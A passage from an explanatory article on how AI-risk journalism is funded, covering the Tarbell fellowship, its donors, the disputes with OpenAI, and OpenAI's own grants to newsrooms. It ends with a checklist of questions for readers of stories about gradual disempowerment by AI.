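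Reporters could create their own occasions for a story by visiting the same company or ministry every year and asking the same questions, such as how often staff overruled the AI and whether anyone could still do the job without it. The visits would be expensive, and most would produce no news.

### Who paid for the reporting

Donors can fund reporting that newsrooms otherwise wouldn't, but they may have views about the subject. CBS disclosed under Raviv's byline that he is a fellow funded through the nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a profile on a donations website, describes the fellowship as a 12-month programme that places journalists at major newsrooms to cover AI. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, the centre's funders have included the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and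 Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. All three also fund work on the dangers of advanced AI.

In an earlier case, NBC News published an article by another fellow in October 2025 about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics, including the Future of Life Institute. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes a Semafor report that OpenAI complained privately to NBC because the institute partly funded the organisation that had paid the article's author. The article disclosed that link, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that OpenAI declined to comment on its complaint.

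Tarbell told Semafor that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows publish. It promises on its website that neither the centre nor its donors control the content, and that it chooses fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". Downes, who writes about education and technology, answered that the centre has already used its influence by choosing the fellows.

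The firewall and Downes's objection concern different kinds of influence. A firewall can stop a donor from ordering or changing an article, but a donor who helps pay for reporters interested in AI risk will probably get more articles about AI risk, even if every reporter is independent. Someone could test for this by comparing the subjects that fellows and other reporters at the same outlets choose, and how often each group quotes doubters. Downes would expect Raviv's choice of subject, but a reporter free to choose any subject might equally have chosen it after the September warnings.

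Harsher critics see a business motive behind the warnings. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, complains in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* that the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz helps fund think tanks, lobbyists and the journalists who cover them while owning a large stake in Anthropic. It accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that keep out competitors. That motive fits the gradual scenario poorly, because Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own or decide, which would cost both Anthropic and its rivals money.

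AI companies also pay for journalism. OpenAI and Microsoft jointly gave $5 million in grants and $5 million in credits for their products to a local news project, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Five newsrooms were each due to get $500,000 to hire someone to work on AI for two years. Axios disclosed in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that OpenAI had access to part of its archives and was helping to pay for its expansion into several cities. Axios often reports on OpenAI and gives the same assurance of editorial independence as Tarbell, so a reader who discounts Raviv's article because of his funding has the same reason to discount Axios' coverage.

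### Questions for the next story

- Who loses power, and over what? A story about users who can't write an email without help is about reliance. A story about gradual disempowerment should explain why an employer or a government would stop needing people.
- Would the suggested remedy work for one careful person acting alone? If so, the writer has probably left out competition.
- Does the claim come from a measurement, an argument or somebody's impression? "Study" and "experts warn" can describe any of them.
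- Who used the most frightening phrase? If it appears in the headline but in nobody's quotation, it may be the writer's own.
- Which step do informed critics reject? It helps more to know that Davidson expects people to keep their capital than that "some experts disagree".
- Who pays the reporter, and do the same donors fund the researchers in the story?
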